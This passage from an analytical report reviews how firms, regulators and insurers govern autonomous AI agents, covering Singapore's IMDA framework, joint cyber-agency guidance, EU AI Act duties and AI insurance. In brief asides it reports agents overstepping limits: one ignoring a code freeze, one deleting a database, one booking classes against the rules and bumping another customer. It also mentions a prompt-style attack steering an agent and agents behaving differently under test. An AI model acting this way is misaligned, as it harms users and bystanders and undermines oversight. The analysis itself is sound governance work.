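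Telukunta and colleagues argue that the gap in controls on groups of agents is probably real, because none of the 22 agent-management tools they examined fully covers those controls. But they also scored the tools from public documentation, and a large firm can build its own tools. They write that they have run a mechanism for every principle in their framework, in systems at the scale of a Fortune 50 company, so at least one large company seems to have had the controls that are missing from the public record. Other firms may not have needed them, since a company with a single agent scores zero even though it has no group to control.

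The paper also applies the 3/*n* rule to the 35 zeros and concludes that fewer than 8.6% of similar deployments have any control on groups. The rule requires a random sample and a reliable check of each case, but the study had neither. At most, the result suggests few firms publish such controls.

Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that they measured disclosure and describe the scores as lower bounds. Some scores may still overstate oversight, because a job advertisement for an oversight role counts as evidence even if nobody has filled the post. Firms also have ordinary reasons not to disclose their controls. They publish case studies to promote results, and a detailed account of how a company shuts down its agents could help an attacker.

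The AI Agent Index handled missing information better, because Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they could find no public information and "none" only when they had confirmed that something was absent. As of the end of 2025, 135 of the 240 entries on safety had no public information, and 25 of the 30 agents had no published internal safety results. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The index covers agent developers, not the firms that use agents, but it points to the same lack of published information.

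CASE also includes a promising standard of evidence for granting autonomy, separate from its maturity scores. A firm would set an error budget, the number of bad decisions it will tolerate. If 99.9% of decisions must be acceptable, the budget for 10,000 decisions is ten errors. The agent gains autonomy while plenty of the budget remains and loses it as errors use the budget up. None of the three main schemes both raises and lowers autonomy based on measured errors. The formula counts a mislabelled ticket the same as a $50,000 loss, so a firm would need to weight errors by severity. Outsiders would learn much more about a firm's controls from its error budget and the dates on which it cut an agent's autonomy than from its place in any of the five bands.

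## What governments and insurers require before an agent acts alone

A firm that sets its own error budget can also raise it when a launch is running late. Outsiders could deter this by fining the firm, refusing to insure its agent or suing over the damage. So far, governments have mostly given advice. The European Union has passed binding oversight duties, but they start in December 2027 at the earliest and would not apply to most of the agents described earlier.

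### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote one of the more detailed official guides to deploying agents. The country's digital minister announced it in Davos on 22 January (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that IMDA updated the guide on 20 May with industry feedback and real company cases.

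IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) says firms should assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people accountable for what agents do, test and monitor the agents, and give users the information and training they need. IMDA prefers software-enforced limits to written instructions, which an agent can ignore, as Replit's agent did with a code freeze that existed only as text.

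IMDA advises firms to require a person's approval at four kinds of checkpoint:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

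The second item, read literally, would require approval for every email and every $5 refund. Elsewhere, IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, so each firm has to decide which actions need approval.

IMDA also wants firms to audit their reviewers, and suggests tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate, like the one for Claude Code's approval prompts, proves little by itself. Response times are more informative, because someone who approves a long command in one second cannot have read it. Neither measure shows how many dangerous actions reviewers miss.

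IMDA recommends that, before deployment, firms test whether an agent completes its tasks, follows company policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs, and copes with errors. They should test whole workflows as well as final outputs, test agents both alone and together, and repeat tests on varied data in realistic conditions. This is good advice, but it sets no maximum failure rate, so a firm that accepts a 5% failure rate can follow it as closely as one that accepts one failure in 30,000. IMDA leaves each firm to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. It lists the Cloud Security Alliance's trust framework as further reading but does not adopt its accuracy thresholds.

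More than 60 companies have commented on the guide since January. Contributors include sellers of agents such as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, users such as the banks DBS and OCBC, and several government agencies. Companies that run agents know where the agents fail, which makes the advice more practical. They also have little reason to propose a limit that would delay their products, although IMDA does not publish who asked for what. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale. That view suits the sellers, but the evidence on approval fatigue also supports it.

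### Company cases in the May update

Dayos, a business software company, replaced its IT ticketing system with its own agent and saved $121,000 a year in licences. Dayos first scored each type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of tickets without an engineer, proposes fixes for an engineer to approve in another 30%, and does not work on the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

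The 60% includes password resets and requests for access, which Dayos considers fully reversible. But withdrawing access doesn't recover data that the wrong person has already copied. The person who made the request also confirms the agent's proposal, so an impostor asking for a colleague's password would confirm it. A reviewer audits a sample of these tickets every two weeks, which could be far too late. Dayos' scoring method is sensible, but its results depend heavily on what a firm counts as reversible.

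GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, widened access to AI coding agents in stages. In October 2025 it gave two agents to its own staff, for use only on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, it built central logging and a way to connect agents to approved tools, and had testers attack the safeguards. It then began extending access to developers at other agencies, with contractors to follow. GovTech does not give an error rate from the first phase or say what result would have stopped the second.

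The most useful case reports failures found when Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. When the agent filled in applications for social assistance, it included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases. In another test, a malicious chatbot sometimes got the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses. IMDA's summary gives no rates for either failure, so another firm cannot use it to decide how much testing would be enough.

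### The cyber agencies' advice to start small

On 1 May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), sorts the risks into five categories.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
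|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker uses a procurement agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The firm sets the agent up insecurely | A support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way | An agent turns off security updates to avoid restarting a server |
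| Structural | Failures spread between connected agents and tools | One agent accepts another's invented output as fact |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace which decision caused the harm | Several agents share the work of approving a payment |

In a hypothetical procurement example, a firm gives its agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems "to reduce friction", and checks the permissions only once. The example illustrates commercial pressure well.

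The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive data. Organisations should widen access in phases and evaluate agents continuously to decide when to expand or withdraw their autonomy. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and a person should approve high-impact actions beforehand. Unusually for this field, the agencies also suggest asking whether the task needs doing at all.

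The cyber agencies' advice is stricter than Singapore's approach. One of IMDA's cases is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. The agent calculates salaries and handles payments within limits that the human resources director sets each month. Secure hardware enforces those limits and keeps salaries and bank details away from the agent. These are strong controls, but few people would call payroll low-risk, so a firm could follow Singapore's guide and still use agents for riskier work than the cyber agencies advise.

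The agencies want evaluation to decide when an agent gains autonomy, but they also warn that current methods can make reliable validation "nearly impossible" and that agents may behave differently when tested. If both warnings are right, firms don't yet have a dependable test for granting more autonomy, and keeping agents on low-risk tasks is the sensible response. A business unit that wants to move faster could still quote the advice on phased deployment and leave out the warnings.

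For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. If two agents each miss 17% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, about 3% get past both. If both run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the share stays at 17%. A firm that uses this control should measure how often its agents miss the same dangerous actions.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed up with advice that included live monitoring and ways to halt an agent. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that autonomy should increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". Confidence, like ExxonMobil's "operational confidence", can grow without new evidence, so the advice would be stronger if it mentioned only assurance.

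An incident the following month showed that an agent doing a seemingly low-risk task can harm someone who has no say in its permissions, even when its user loses nothing. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

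Neither guide is binding. The law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* (2026) describes Singapore's framework as a best-practice guide, and the cyber agencies state that their material is general and not legal advice. Existing laws, such as those on data protection, still apply. The guides may gain some force indirectly if a customer writes them into a contract or a claimant uses them to show what a careful firm would have done.

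### The European Union's delayed duties

*Article 26* of the EU's AI Act imposes duties on deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use.

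These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than a month before that date, because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late and compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as hiring, education, essential services and critical infrastructure | From 2 December 2027 |
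| Systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if they are already in use |

Most transparency requirements still applied from August 2026 despite the delay, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

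The scope of these duties matters as much as their dates. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, but one that issues refunds or edits a company's code normally would not, even if it could do expensive damage. The duties would probably not have applied to the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

The exemption for existing systems also rewards fast deployment. A firm that puts a hiring agent into use in November 2027 can avoid the duties until the design changes significantly, while a firm that spends another two months testing the same agent cannot. If replacing the language model does not count as a significant change, an agent could behave very differently and remain exempt.

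Article 26 requires deployers to assign a competent overseer, but not to measure how many errors that person catches. It also lets deployers decide how to organise their own resources for oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observed before the delay that firms often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight and assume it is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for a hiring agent, but not whether that person has time to read its recommendations.

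The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the providers define before testing. Neither Singapore nor the cyber agencies require thresholds to be set in advance. The Act also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of the deployers' duties. The risk of such a fine could lead a firm to pay for oversight that its own losses would not justify.

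### Insurers that exclude AI and insurers that cover it

Insurers can act sooner than regulators because they can change a policy's terms at renewal. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

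Each insurer decides whether to use these exclusions, so their existence does not show how many firms have lost cover. General liability policies mainly cover injury, damaged property and claims such as defamation, so they would rarely have paid for a deleted database even without the exclusions. Exclusions in cyber or professional liability policies would matter more to most firms that use agents.

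An insurance exclusion makes a firm bear more of the loss, so it should make the firm more careful. This works only if the firm notices the change and could afford the loss. If a small company goes bankrupt after an agent's mistake, its customers bear the losses it cannot pay.

Other companies sell insurance against AI failures. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, combines a standard, an audit and insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that AI vendors can be certified against the standard, AIUC-1, and that AIUC offers liability cover to them and their customers. According to AiNews, ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, introduced an insurance policy in February 2026 that depends on AIUC-1 certification.

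Certification requires more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other hostile tests of safety, security, reliability and data privacy. BSI, the British standards body, also audits the company's own controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job seekers, reports that certificates last a year, with technical retests at least every quarter. Safer systems get better insurance terms, and the makers of riskier ones must fix faults before they can buy cover. The insurance covers losses from invented answers, leaked data and faulty actions through tools.

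That process is more demanding than what either government guide describes, because an agent can fail it. How strict it is depends on the pass mark and on what the audit covers. Zeltser, a security specialist, advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditors examined, because a certificate for "the agent" may not apply to the version a customer uses. Vendors can also meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone. Quarterly retests are much better than none, but a vendor that changes its model the day after a retest could sell an untested version for almost three months.

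arc42's *AIUC-1* points out that the standard is a commercial initiative by a single small company. AIUC also markets certification as a way to speed up sales. Its founder, Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that legal ambiguities hold up adoption and that a single standard makes it "massively simple". A certificate can serve this purpose and still require real evidence, but AIUC benefits when more vendors pass.

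### Why an insurer would want proof

An insurer loses money if it mistakes a dangerous agent for a safe one. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year, and each harmful action leads to a $1,000 claim.

| Harmful actions | Harmful actions a year | Expected claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1,667 | 600 | $600,000 |

If the insurer charges $50,000 for each agent, it makes $40,000 on the first, before expenses, and loses $50,000 on the second, so it has a reason to pay for tests that distinguish them. A business unit with a launch date may prefer not to know which agent it has. An AIUC co-founder and an auditor similarly argue on Zeno.FM's podcast *AIUC-1* that insurance gives the tester "skin in the game".

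The third row shows why 5,000 simulations are not enough to set the price. By the 3/*n* rule, an agent that passes all of them could still fail in 0.06% of similar cases. The simulations are also deliberately hostile, so an agent's failure rate in ordinary work may be much lower. To estimate that rate, an insurer would need logs of hundreds of thousands of real actions and a way to find the harmful ones. It could offer a discount to firms that share their logs.

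The incentive is also weaker if the company that runs the tests does not pay the claims. AIUC's cover is connected to Lloyd's of London, an insurance market. If underwriters there pay most of the claims while AIUC earns fees and commission, AIUC mainly risks its reputation and future business. Their contract would show how much of the loss AIUC shares.

Kvist compares AI insurance with fire insurance and car crash tests. Fire and car insurers could learn from regular fires and crashes, but claims involving agents are still few. If 1,000 insured agents produced four claims in a year, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about one to ten claims a year. An insurer could charge less than half of what it needs and not find out for several years. By then, its clients might be using different models.

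Fires also tend to happen separately, while one faulty model can affect every firm that uses it. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. It would pay $10 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, its annual payout would exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. But if every client runs the same model and the whole risk comes from a shared fault, the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. Testing each client's agent separately may not reveal such a fault, so the insurer would also have to limit how many of its clients depend on one model.

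Competition between insurers can weaken their evidence requirements before any of these losses appear. If one insurer requires weeks of testing and another accepts a questionnaire, a firm in a hurry will probably choose the second. That insurer collects premiums immediately and may not see the claims until later. It can also protect itself with a low maximum payout or a broad exclusion, both of which cost less than testing agents.

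Even a strict insurer cares only about losses that lead to claims. The gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list is unlikely to sue, and so are shoppers who don't contest a wrongly refused refund. Insurance can also make a firm less careful. If the insurer pays 80% of a firm's losses, the firm has only a fifth of the financial incentive to review an agent's actions, unless the insurer requires review or raises the premium when the firm stops reviewing.

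One kind of insurance policy sets a performance threshold. The Financial Times reported in May 2025 that Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's, would pay for some losses when an AI system performed worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The insurer has to measure performance before writing such a policy, and someone has to keep measuring it afterward. These measurements are useful evidence for deciding whether to give an agent more autonomy. But the policy covers deterioration, so an agent that was always 85% accurate might never trigger a payment.

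### Vendor or deploying firm

When an agent harms a customer, the firm that deployed it is usually the easiest to sue. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The award was only about C$800, a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Even so, a firm that lets an agent act is unlikely to have a better defence.

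Vendors can face claims too. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed a discrimination case to proceed against Workday, which sells hiring software. The court accepted that a vendor could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, if they had delegated the screening of applicants to its software. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, which the company denies. If other courts follow this reasoning, a vendor's legal risk could grow as its product becomes more autonomous, because the argument depends on how much of the decision the employer handed over.

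In its case for IMDA's framework, Workday describes a recruiting agent for its own operations that screens candidates but does not make hiring decisions. A vendor that sold such an agent would leave the employer with the final decision and probably more of the liability. This is fair if the employer's staff assess the candidates themselves. If they approve whatever the agent recommends, the employer has accepted responsibility for decisions its staff did not make.

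Contracts cover much of what governments and insurers don't. Suppose a retailer pays a vendor $12,000 a month for an agent, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, a common arrangement in business software. If the agent causes a $1 million loss through the vendor's fault, the retailer can recover at most $144,000 and must bear the other $856,000. The vendor therefore has much less reason to limit a loss once it exceeds the cap.

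IMDA advises firms to clarify each party's obligations and to consider contract terms on security, data protection and performance guarantees. If those terms leave gaps, the firm should reconsider whether the deployment fits its tolerance for risk. A performance guarantee could set a maximum rate of harmful actions and provide compensation if the agent exceeded it. Large buyers may be able to negotiate one, but small firms will usually have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

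### Security chiefs' fear of personal liability

Liability can also affect the people who approve agents. Pogorelec reports on a Trellix survey of 600 chief information security officers at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Of these officers, 69% worry about their own liability, 92% said their accountability for insider incidents had grown this year, and 74% said their board did not clearly understand the risk.

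Trellix asked about insider risk in general, which includes careless and malicious employees as well as agents, and people caused most of the incidents. At companies that reported any incidents, AI and other autonomous systems accounted for 28% of them on average. The answers also show worry rather than legal exposure, since the published results do not include how many security chiefs had been sued or penalised. Trellix sells security products, so it has an interest in customers feeling personally at risk.

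If the worry is real, it could make enterprises slower to grant autonomy, because a security chief gains little from a quick launch and may be blamed for a failure. But it could also add paperwork without making agents safer. Security chiefs can protect themselves with a vendor's certificate and a risk acceptance signed by the business unit, even if nobody has measured how often the agent does harm. Trellix could find out which response is more common by asking security chiefs whether they had blocked or demoted an agent in the past year, and what evidence they had used.
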